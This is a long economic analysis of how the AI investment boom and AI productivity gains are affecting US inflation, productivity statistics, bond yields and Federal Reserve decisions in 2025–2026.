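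Between mid-2004 and mid-2006 the Fed raised its policy rate from 1% to 5.25%, but the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by only about half a percentage point. Mishkin cites evidence that the saving glut held long-term rates down by reducing the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. He considers the effect modest and stresses that the Fed still controlled short-term rates.

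Unlike China's export boom, the AI build-out puts upward pressure on US interest rates because it uses up savings. Chinese companies built their export factories in China, largely with Chinese savings. American companies are building much of the AI industry at home, partly with borrowed money. Spending the $1.5 trillion of announced data-centre investment over five years would take up about 1% of US GDP a year. In 2006, by comparison, foreigners were lending the United States about 6% of its GDP. Foreigners are also helping to pay for the AI build-out by buying American shares and bonds, so US interest rates may rise less than the investment alone would suggest.

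AI could lower interest rates once the build-out slows. If it shifted income to rich owners, as in the model by Fornaro and Wolf, it would create a saving glut, and rates would fall as they did in the 2000s. But that would be years away, and the cause would be weak spending rather than the boom Warsh has described.

### How far AI resembles cheap imports

The best argument for comparing AI with globalization is that both add to the supply of labour. China and India brought more than a billion workers into the world economy, as Mishkin notes, and AI can do some of the work of accountants, programmers and call-centre staff. Services make up about two-thirds of US consumer spending, and imports have hardly affected most of them. Suppose AI can do work that makes up 20% of the cost of everything households buy, and that this work gets 4% cheaper each year. If firms passed on all the savings,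 inflation would be 0.8 percentage points lower, four times the effect of the imported goods in the earlier example.

Changes in pay could also affect prices more than they did with trade. In the industries Jaravel and Sager studied, pay would have had to fall 20% to lower prices by 2%. In a law firm where pay makes up 60% of the price, a fall of a little over 3% would be enough. Smaller raises than usual over two or three years would have the same effect, compared with what clients would otherwise have paid, and a bookkeeper who knows that software can do half her job may not ask for a large raise.

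Margins are harder to predict. Chinese competition lowered prices most where a few firms had dominated, and AI could similarly help small law or software firms challenge large ones. But these firms will have to buy their AI, and if only a few companies sell the best models, those companies could raise their prices and keep much of the saving.

American shops could also sell Chinese televisions as soon as they arrived, without reorganizing their businesses or waiting for new power lines. The factories' demand for land, workers and electricity fell mostly on China, and it affected Americans mainly through oil and metal prices. AI requires construction in the United States before Americans can use the product.

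## US productivity and price data during the AI build-out

Klein reports that in July 2026 Warsh described the economy as being in "a race" between efficiency gains and business spending, and that the spending has pushed up prices from land to laptops. Official statistics now cover more than three years of the AI build-out. Economists can trace some price increases in that data to AI, but they mostly can't trace the faster productivity growth to it.

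### Productivity since 2023

Output per hour in US businesses grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed briefing *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026). That rate is a little over halfway from the slow pace of 2005–2022 to the pace of the computer boom.

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
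|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for effort | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

US productivity grew in bursts during 2025 and 2026. According to The Productivity Institute, it rose at annual rates of 4.1% and 4.9% in the second and third quarters of 2025, then slowed to 1.6% in the fourth quarter and 0.8% in early 2026. Growth jumped again to 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, leaving productivity 2.4% higher than a year earlier (Mutikani 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Manufacturing contributed little to the latest jump. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported first estimates that put manufacturing productivity growth at only 0.3%.

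Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only about a fifth of the pickup in productivity growth since 2023. Li attributes 1.3 points of the 2.5% growth to more equipment per worker and more intensive use of staff and machines, which together contributed nearly twice as much as before. The quarterly data in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* are weaker still. TFP grew 1.1% over the year to mid-2026 but fell 0.4% after adjusting for how intensively staff and machines were used.

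This matters for inflation because equipment costs money. Suppose a firm spends $70 on labour and $30 on equipment for each unit it makes. If it buys more machines and the figures become $66 and $34, its unit labour cost falls by almost 6%, but its total cost is still $100, so it can't cut its price without reducing its profit per unit. Rising TFP would lower its total cost.

### Why the first figures change

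Statisticians calculate productivity from spending, prices and hours worked, and Klein points out that all three contain errors. Quoting quarterly growth at an annual rate magnifies the errors. If the first estimate of a quarter's output is 0.3% too low, productivity growth will look about 1.2 percentage points too slow.

| Quarter | First estimate of productivity growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
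| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

In the first few months after publication, productivity estimates usually change because of new information about output. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of output growth in early 2026 from 1.5% to 1%, which accounts for the whole downward revision to productivity growth, from 0.8% to 0.3%.

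Corrections to hours take longer, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its payroll survey only once a year against the records employers file for unemployment insurance. In early 2026 the Bureau lowered its figures for hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 but did not change its output figures. This raised estimated average productivity growth for the current business cycle from 2% to 2.2% a year.

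The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes a possible flaw in this check. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give the payroll survey, but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The check may therefore remove the hours of people who are still working, which would make productivity look higher than it is.

Productivity growth over a full year is steadier, but not steady enough to isolate AI's effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the next estimate was 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is as large as the low end of the range Barr cites for AI's yearly contribution to total factor productivity.

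### The odds that a boom has begun

St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25% probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026, Musalem reported. They use a method that the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich published in 2007, which works roughly as follows:

1. Assume that trend productivity growth is always either fast or slow, and usually stays that way for years before it switches.
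2. Estimate from past data how fast each kind of growth is, how long it tends to last, and how much single quarters vary around it.
3. When new figures arrive, calculate how likely they would be under fast growth and under slow growth, and move the probability towards whichever fits better.
4. Do this for pay and consumer spending as well as productivity. In the long run all three should grow together, so a jump in productivity alone is weaker evidence.

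A simplified version of the model that uses only productivity shows why the probability of being in a fast-growth period moves slowly. Suppose fast growth is 3% a year, slow growth is 1.5%, and a typical quarter differs from the trend by 3 percentage points. A quarter of 4.9% growth is then about one and a half times as likely in a fast period as in a slow one, so it raises the probability from 25% to 34%. Five consecutive quarters like that would raise it to about 75%. The strong third quarter of 2026 has probably increased the St. Louis estimate, but it can't have settled whether the economy is in a fast-growth period.

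The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar model to one measure at a time. It estimates the probability of being in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 as 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. Effort-adjusted TFP then fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the next two quarters, so the TFP-based probability has probably dropped since.

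The San Francisco economists also ran their model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising but still far from 100%, and output per hour gave a more optimistic signal than TFP, as it does now. Economists at the time knew even less, because they had only unrevised figures. A probability of 25% is therefore weak evidence against a boom, though it is also a poor basis for cutting interest rates.

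### Large gains in some jobs, small ones in the total

Studies of particular jobs have found much bigger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI system that suggested replies. Agents with the system resolved about 15% more problems per hour. But customer-service representatives are a little under 2% of US workers. If all of them became 15% more productive, national productivity would get a one-time boost of less than 0.3%.

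Surveys of the whole workforce suggest gains of a similar size. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose work Musalem cites, found in late 2024 that people who used generative AI at work saved 5.4% of their hours. Because most people used it rarely or never, the saving was 1.4% of all hours, which the researchers converted into a productivity gain of about 1.1%. Spread over the two years after ChatGPT appeared, that is roughly half a percentage point a year. St. Louis Fed economists have found that productivity has increased in occupations where AI use is more common.

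However, time saved doesn't always become output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records through 2024 showed no detectable change in their pay or hours. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may check it more carefully or answer old emails, and neither adds to measured output.

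These studies describe AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so today's gains are probably larger, but the national effect still depends on how many firms use AI seriously. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who did most of their analysis at the Federal Reserve Board in June 2026, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on national productivity small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that came before generative AI spread. Musalem attributes the pickup to investment in many kinds of automation after the pandemic, which firms made because labour and other inputs had become expensive.

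If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–2019. AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these only professional services increased its contribution by more than other industries did. This result doesn't support the idea that AI explains most of the extra growth, but the test is crude because there are few industries, their output is hard to measure, and under the J-curve the heaviest adopters might look less productive for a while.

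### Spending on the build-out

The main AI companies committed roughly $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP, to capital investment in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest around $500 billion that year, some of it abroad.

Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4% of GDP. That figure exaggerates AI's contribution to growth because the category includes ordinary office computers and software, and because much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but US output rises by only $40 million.

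The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower housing investment is for now offsetting the upward pressure that data centres put on interest rates. A recovery in housebuilding would remove that offset.

### Prices the build-out has raised

Memory chips are the clearest example. AI servers need a lot of memory, and manufacturers have shifted factories from ordinary memory to the kind these servers use. In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90% to 95% in one quarter. If memory makes up $80 of the price of an $800 laptop, doubling the cost of memory adds 10% to the laptop's price, close to the 9.7% increase in computer prices that Levin reported.

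The rise in electricity prices is harder to attribute to data centres. US consumers paid 6.7% more for electricity in December 2025 than a year earlier, while consumer prices overall rose 2.7%. In the grid that serves the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, the independent market monitor blamed data centres for $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power stations for 2025–26. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, up to 2024, electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the cost of their wires over more sales. Storm damage, ageing equipment and natural gas prices also raised bills.

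Fed governor Lisa Cook has said AI demand is also raising the prices of software, construction labour and water, Axios reported. Some of the increase in software prices pays for new features. In January 2025, Microsoft raised the yearly US price of its personal Office subscription from $70 to $100 when it added an AI assistant. The evidence on construction labour is mostly local, like Goolsbee's example of Cedar Rapids. Weak housebuilding has freed some workers, but some of them, such as roofers, lack the electrical skills that data centres need.

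### How much this adds to inflation

PCE prices rose 3.7% in the year to July 2026. Li breaks this increase down by category of household spending. The figures for housing and for the 2016–2019 total can be calculated from her other numbers.

| Contribution to PCE inflation, in percentage points | 2016–2019 average | Year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, food and other goods | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Services other than housing and energy | 1.1 | 2.0 |
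| Housing | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Total | About 1.6 | 3.7 |

Computers, packaged software and electricity are all in the top row, so their direct effect is some part of that row's 1.2 points. Tariffs and the Iran war also affect prices in that row. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, attributed the rise in inflation first to tariffs and then to energy and food prices since the war began, not to AI (Saphir 2026, *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation*). By October she was warning that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up (Brown and Irwin 2026, *SF Fed president*).

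Tariffs and chip prices affect different products, which helps to separate their effects. Tariffs raise the price of furniture and toys, which contain little or no computer memory. The US government exempted computers and phones from the largest tariffs of April 2025, so most of the later jump in computer prices is probably due to chips. Alberto Cavallo and two co-authors tracked prices at large retailers and estimated that tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to consumer price inflation by autumn 2025.

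The build-out's direct effect appears much smaller. Computers make up less than 1% of household spending, so a 9.7% rise in their prices adds less than 0.1 points to inflation. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the consumer price index, so even if data centres caused all of the 2025 rise in electricity prices beyond general inflation, they added only 0.1 points. Together they add at most 0.2 points, while inflation is 1.7 points above target.

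Indirect effects could be larger, but nobody has a reliable figure for them. A hospital that pays more for servers and power may raise its charges, and households whose AI shares have gone up may spend more on restaurants and travel. Both would add to services inflation, which has risen by almost as much as goods and energy inflation. The PCE index also includes fees for managing investments, which rise automatically with share prices.

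*The Economics of AI Inference* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) estimates how a related cost, that of running AI models, affects US inflation, but the estimate is too unreliable to use. The abstract attributes 0.18 to 0.41 points of US inflation since 2022 to changes in this cost, while the main text gives the same range as the effect of a single change of typical size. The estimated effect of AI costs on prices is also more than five times what the paper's own formula implies with its own parameter values.

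### Where AI has lowered prices

The price of AI has fallen faster than almost any other price. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of running a model as capable as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

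Very little of the fall in AI prices appears in consumer prices. Businesses buy much of the AI, and they tend to switch to better models and use them more, so their bills can rise even as the price of a given task falls sharply. The Minneapolis Fed finds that disinflation from AI is possible but not yet evident. Services, where AI should help most, are adding more to inflation than before the pandemic. But households spend very little directly on lawyers and accountants, so cheaper legal work would reach them mainly through lower costs at other firms.

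### What price indexes record and miss

When a shop replaces an item, the people who compile the consumer price index can treat the new one as equivalent, adjust for the difference in quality, or estimate the price change from similar items. Quality adjustment usually lowers measured inflation in electronics, but during a memory shortage it can raise it. If an $800 laptop now comes with half as much memory, and the missing half is worth $80, buyers are paying $800 for what used to be a $720 machine. The index should record an 11% price increase even though the price tag hasn't changed.

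For AI subscriptions, the error goes the other way. The standard paid version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month from early 2023 through 2025, while the models behind it improved greatly. An index that tracks only the monthly fee misses this improvement and so overstates inflation, but correcting it would make little difference. Suppose US households spend $20 billion a year on such subscriptions, about 0.1% of their total spending. Counting each year's improvement as a halving of the price would then lower measured inflation by only 0.05 percentage points.

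Free services, which the index leaves out, could matter more. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which implies a benefit of about $97 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.5% of consumer spending. If the index had counted that benefit as a price cut spread over two years, inflation would have been about 0.25 percentage points lower each year. But indexes also missed much of the benefit of free search engines, maps and video. AI makes measured inflation less accurate than before only if its uncounted benefits grow faster than those of the earlier services did.

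### Sequence and size

Unit labour costs rose 1.8% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, with pay up about 4.2% and productivity up 2.4%, according to Mutikani. Labour costs were already growing slowly enough to be consistent with inflation just under the Fed's 2% target if profit margins held steady, but tariffs, energy, other inputs and profits kept inflation well above the target.

Faster productivity growth probably helped hold down inflation. If productivity had grown 1.5%, its average rate from 2005 to 2022, and pay had still risen 4.2%, unit labour costs would have risen 2.7%. The faster growth may therefore have reduced inflation by as much as 0.9 percentage points. The true figure is likely to be lower, because firms had to pay for the extra equipment and would probably have given smaller raises if productivity had grown more slowly.

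It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The survey of time savings suggests up to half a point of productivity growth a year if workers turned all the saved time into output, while Carollo and colleagues think the effect is small. AI has also added up to 0.2 points to inflation through direct price increases, and an unknown amount through higher demand. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show whether AI has so far raised or lowered US inflation on balance. Either way, the effect is probably smaller than that of tariffs.

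The order of events also doesn't fit either side of the debate neatly. Productivity growth picked up in 2023, before most firms used AI and the largest data-centre spending began. Supply therefore improved first, but probably for reasons other than AI. Among the effects that economists can attribute to AI with some confidence, higher chip prices came before any clear gain in national productivity.

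A sustained rise in effort-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP), especially in the industries that use AI most, would be better evidence that AI is lowering firms' total costs than further quarters of strong growth in output per hour. Heavy investment alone can produce that growth, so it would not settle the question. Through mid-2026, effort-adjusted TFP was falling.

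## Surveys and bond markets: what people expect from AI

A household that expects AI to raise its income by 10% in five years may buy a car now, while one that expects 1% probably won't change its plans. In the models where anticipated gains raise inflation, everyone behaves like the first household, so it matters how many people actually expect large gains. Investors in AI shares and the companies building data centres clearly do. Most executives and workers expect far less, and bond prices show little sign that bond investors expect faster growth.

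### Executives' forecasts

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries how AI had affected their firms and what they expected over the next three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The British answers came from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of companies. About nine in ten executives said AI had not yet changed productivity or employment at their firm. The table compares some of their forecasts with those of about 3,000 US employees who answered the same questions.

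| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| UK executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The US executives' forecast amounts to about 0.75 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. During the computer boom, productivity growth rose by one to two points, depending on the measure and the years compared.

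These averages may be too low, because executives chose from a few ranges and the researchers counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%. About 12% of executives expected a gain that large. If those executives expected 20%, the average for the four countries would be 2.9% instead of 1.4%. These executives have been good at forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but the effects of a new technology are harder to forecast.

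Early in 2025, British firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.5% over three years. By the winter they expected 1.9%, or about 0.6% a year. The Bank of England forecast in February that potential productivity growth across the whole economy would reach only 0.8% by 2028, according to MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*. If both are right, everything other than AI will contribute almost nothing to that growth. British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce planned to make about two-thirds of the reduction by hiring fewer people.

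Executives credited AI with raising output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, according to *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, March 2026). The figure comes from the CFO Survey of US finance chiefs, run by Duke University and the Richmond and Atlanta Feds, and a smaller survey. But the same executives' estimates of AI's effect on their revenue and staff numbers imply a gain of only about 0.6%, according to the full paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026).

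Few US firms planned layoffs. Companies with at least 500 workers expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected almost no change. About a quarter of the firms buying equipment in early 2026 did so at least partly to rely less on labour, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026).

### Lower prices or higher profits

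Executives in these surveys weren't asked how they would divide a cost saving between customers, staff and shareholders, but some of their other answers offer clues. For 2026, the large US firms expected AI to raise output per worker by 3.1%, cut employment by 0.7% and raise revenue by 1.8%. Taken literally, these forecasts imply that output would rise 2.4%, faster than revenue, so the firms' average price would fall by about 0.5%. The same calculation for smaller firms gives a fall of a little over 1%.

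Baslandze and colleagues instead think the gap exists because the extra revenue has yet to arrive and some of the gain is in quality. They found that productivity gains were associated mainly with new products and better ways of reaching customers, and less with cutting costs. Executives expected AI to change their labour cost per worker and other operating costs by less than 0.4%. A firm that earns more because its product is better may have no saving to pass on, and its higher revenue may partly come from higher prices.

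In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues surveyed around 6,000 firms for the European Central Bank. The 7% of firms that used AI heavily expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did. Lighter users expected about the same price increases as non-users. Heavy users may be recovering the cost of AI or charging for better products, but they also expected faster sales growth, so they may be firms with strong demand. If heavy users are of average size, their extra price increases would add only about 0.06 points to the average across all firms.

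Italian firms that had adopted AI expected smaller increases in their own prices and lower inflation two and four years ahead than other firms did, according to SUERF's *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*. This is the most direct survey support for Warsh's claim. However, adoption also made the firms more profitable, so they probably kept part of the savings.

AI may raise companies' costs before it produces large gains to share. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 151 senior employees in financial services, more than 70% expected AI to raise operating costs over the next three years, although most thought productivity would rise faster (ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's AI Adoption Is Set to Drive Hiring Boom for Now* (2025)).

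Firms' overall plans in 2026 showed no sign of AI disinflation. In the CFO Survey's first-quarter round, the typical US firm expected its prices and unit costs each to rise 3% over the year, its revenue 5% and its number of employees 1.6%, according to *US CFOs Had Projected Solid 2026 Growth Until Iran Happened* (2026). Subtracting price increases and hiring from revenue growth leaves only about 0.4% for growth in output per worker, though the result is inexact because each figure is the median of a separate answer. City AM's *Inflation expectations softer than predicted ahead of interest rate decision* reported that British firms planned to raise prices by 3.6% over the following year.

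Executives' plans may also be a poor guide to what they end up charging. A law firm that intends to keep the money it saves by using AI will have to lower its fees if a rival does so first.

### Workers and economists

The survey of US employees is the closest of these to a survey of household beliefs, although it asked about their firms and not their own incomes. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 0.92% over three years, AI News reported. If all of that went into pay, someone earning $60,000 would get about $550 more a year after three years, which is too little to justify much more spending now. Employees also expected AI to add jobs at their firms, so the average worker had little reason to save more for fear of losing their job. These findings support Philip Lane's doubt that households will spend far ahead of AI's gains. Households with large holdings of AI shares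 are a likelier source of extra demand, because their wealth has already risen.

Most economists in a February 2026 poll doubted that AI would affect monetary policy soon. The Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked 45 economists about Warsh's claim, and Asia Business Daily reported that 25 of them (56%) expected no major effect in the near term. They thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to the Financial Times article quoted in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*.

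This answer covers both inflation and the neutral rate, which AI could move in opposite directions. An economist who expected AI to lower inflation by half a point and raise the neutral rate by the same amount would reject it without agreeing with Warsh. The poll also covered only two years, so someone could expect a large boom in the 2030s and still choose "negligible". Axios reported that in a later World Economic Forum survey, economists expected notable gains in most sectors to take another two years, longer than they had thought at the start of 2026.

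### Real interest rates in the bond market

Bond investors, unlike survey respondents, have money at stake. The US government sells both ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds, called TIPS, whose payments rise with the consumer price index. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real interest rate, while the yield on an ordinary bond also has to compensate investors for inflation. At the end of 2025, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded about 4.2% and ten-year TIPS about 1.9%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is called breakeven inflation, because the two bonds pay the same if inflation averages that rate.

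A breakeven of 2.3% is roughly what investors should expect if the Fed meets its 2% target, because breakevens are based on the consumer price index, which usually rises a little faster than the PCE index the Fed targets. It is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI, since those who trust the Fed will expect inflation near 2% with or without an AI boom.

Real yields are a better guide to what investors expect from AI, but they also include compensation for committing money for a long time and for holding TIPS, which are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries. Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates of the neutral rate remove some or all of this compensation. They measure the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, when the Fed's current policy should matter less. The estimates differ by about a percentage point, but each rose by roughly one point between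 its low in 2020 or 2021 and 2025.

Most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022, so AI can't explain much of the early part. Government borrowing is another possible cause. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 estimate by Thomas Laubach that long-term real rates rise about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. By that estimate, an increase of 4% of GDP would account for the whole rise. But the rate changes they measured around 52 pieces of budget news added up to only about a fifth of it.

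### A test for transformative AI

Some researchers expect AI to speed up growth enormously, and some fear it could kill everyone. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who believed either would demand much higher real interest rates, because people who expect to be rich soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save.

If investors were sure that consumption would grow 2% a year for ten years and then 10% a year for twenty, they would expect average growth of 7.3% over the thirty years. With impatience of 0.5% and a coefficient of one on growth, the standard formula gives a 30-year real rate of nearly 8%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction would add about three percentage points. Actual 30-year real yields were below 2% when Chow and colleagues first proposed the test in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative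 AI was unlikely for several decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

Data across countries provide some support for the test. A later version of the paper found that real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link.

The theory is less certain than the example makes it look. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less to people when they are richer. But if growth brings a cure for a disease that nobody can treat today, a dollar saved for later could be worth more, and people would save more.

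The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the income from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled a world in which people's share of AI's future earnings depends on their wealth when it arrives. People then compete to own AI companies and lend only if the return is as good, so interest rates rise sharply. But Blockworks reports that in a second paper by Maresca, the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Low real rates are therefore stronger evidence against a widely shared boom that investors are confident about than against one whose gains go to a few. In March 2026, on the podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

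### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that real yields fall when a better AI model comes out. Real yields should rise instead if investors expect AI to raise growth. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They compared yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Ordinary Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and TIPS yields fell too.

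To check whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. If releases had no effect, results this extreme would occur about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and about 13% of the time with 30. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when forecasters brought forward the date at which they expected general AI, and changed little around the other 13, when forecasters pushed it back.

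With a coefficient of two, the standard formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe given that investors were bidding up AI shares at the same time. Andrews and Farboodi mention several other explanations. The gains may go to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds expect to consume less. Rich shareholders may also put most of their gains into bonds.

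In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron also dispute that falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Kung argues that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. This also fits the explanation based on who gains, because open models probably spread the gains more widely, so more people would expect to be better off.

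Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia responded clearly to the releases, which is a reason for caution. Important news about AI should have moved Nvidia's share price, although share prices vary so much that a small response would be hard to detect. Christensen and Rudebusch's finding that the neutral rate fell is not independent confirmation, because they took their release dates from Andrews and Farboodi.

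The study's results on breakeven inflation bear most directly on Warsh's claim. After releases that forecasters took as good news, breakeven inflation rose slightly at short maturities and fell at long ones, though only the fall at the longest maturities was even marginally significant. After disappointing releases, it fell at all maturities, and most at short ones. This pattern is consistent with investors expecting AI progress to raise demand first and lower costs later, but the estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence of that.

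## Central bank decisions and statements in 2025 and 2026

In Warsh's first half-year or so as Fed chair, through early December 2026, the FOMC raised its policy rate once and never lowered it, and nearly all its members expected to raise it again. Their main concerns were energy prices, tariffs and inflation that was spreading to more goods and services, so these decisions are weak evidence about AI's effect on inflation in the 2030s. They are better evidence on whether officials will set a lower rate now because of AI, which they have not done so far.

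### From holding to raising rates

The Fed lowered its rate by 0.75 percentage points in 2025, to a target range of 3.5% to 3.75%, and kept it there through July 2026.

| Meeting in 2026 | Decision | Disagreement among officials |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hold at 3.5% to 3.75% | Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller voted for a quarter-point cut |
| June | Hold | Many expected a higher rate by the end of the year, and many did not |
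| July | Hold | Three regional Fed presidents voted for an increase |
| September | Increase to between 3.75% and 4% | 16 of 18 expected at least one more increase in 2026 |
| October | Hold | Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for an increase |

Awesome Capital's *Fed 'mixed views on AI'* (2026) reports the January votes. Waller, a Fed governor, was worried about a weak job market at the time. By November he wanted a half-point increase, twice the usual size, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). The rate he favoured had risen by one percentage point in under a year. His reasons, which did not include AI, were that core prices had been rising at an annual rate of about 3.5% and that businesses increasingly believed their customers would accept price increases of about 3%.

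Warsh chaired his first meeting in June. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) described one faction that saw continuing price pressure from the AI build-out and another that expected falling energy prices to lower inflation. KLKN-TV's *Fed minutes* reported that officials disagreed about where the rate would end the year. By July the pressure for an increase had grown, and SentiSense's *Fed minutes reveal officials leaning toward a rate hike amid stubborn inflation* reported a nine-to-three vote to hold rates.

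The September increase was the Fed's first in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Warsh called the 2025 cuts, which the Fed made before he arrived, a "dose of accommodation" and said the Fed intended to remove some or all of it, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). In 2025, he had argued that AI would allow lower rates.

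In October the FOMC paused to collect more information. Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reported that Cook and Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted to raise the rate by another quarter point immediately. Almost all officials expected further increases if the economy developed as they anticipated, and two mentioned a possible half-point increase in December, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026).

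The October hold was the latest decision as of 5 December. All 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected a quarter-point increase the following week, to between 4% and 4.25%, and 52 of them expected at least one more after that (International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026)).

### How Warsh's position changed

Warsh made his boldest claims in his November 2025 op-ed and an interview the next month, before he had any responsibility for interest rates. At his confirmation hearing in April 2026, he promised that the Fed would focus more narrowly on stable prices and employment (Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026)). He took office in May.

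By July he was telling senators that AI spending would probably raise measured prices over the following year. In September, according to EY, he attributed the rise in bond yields to the AI investment boom's demand for capital, stronger growth expectations and geopolitics. The point about demand for capital is close to his critics' argument about the neutral rate, although he was talking about long-term bonds and not the Fed's own rate.

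Warsh went further in Bangkok on 16 October, saying that AI spending was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side and that central bankers had to recognise it as a shock (ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026)). He still thought AI would eventually bring more productivity and wealth, but expected the path there to be "very bumpy".

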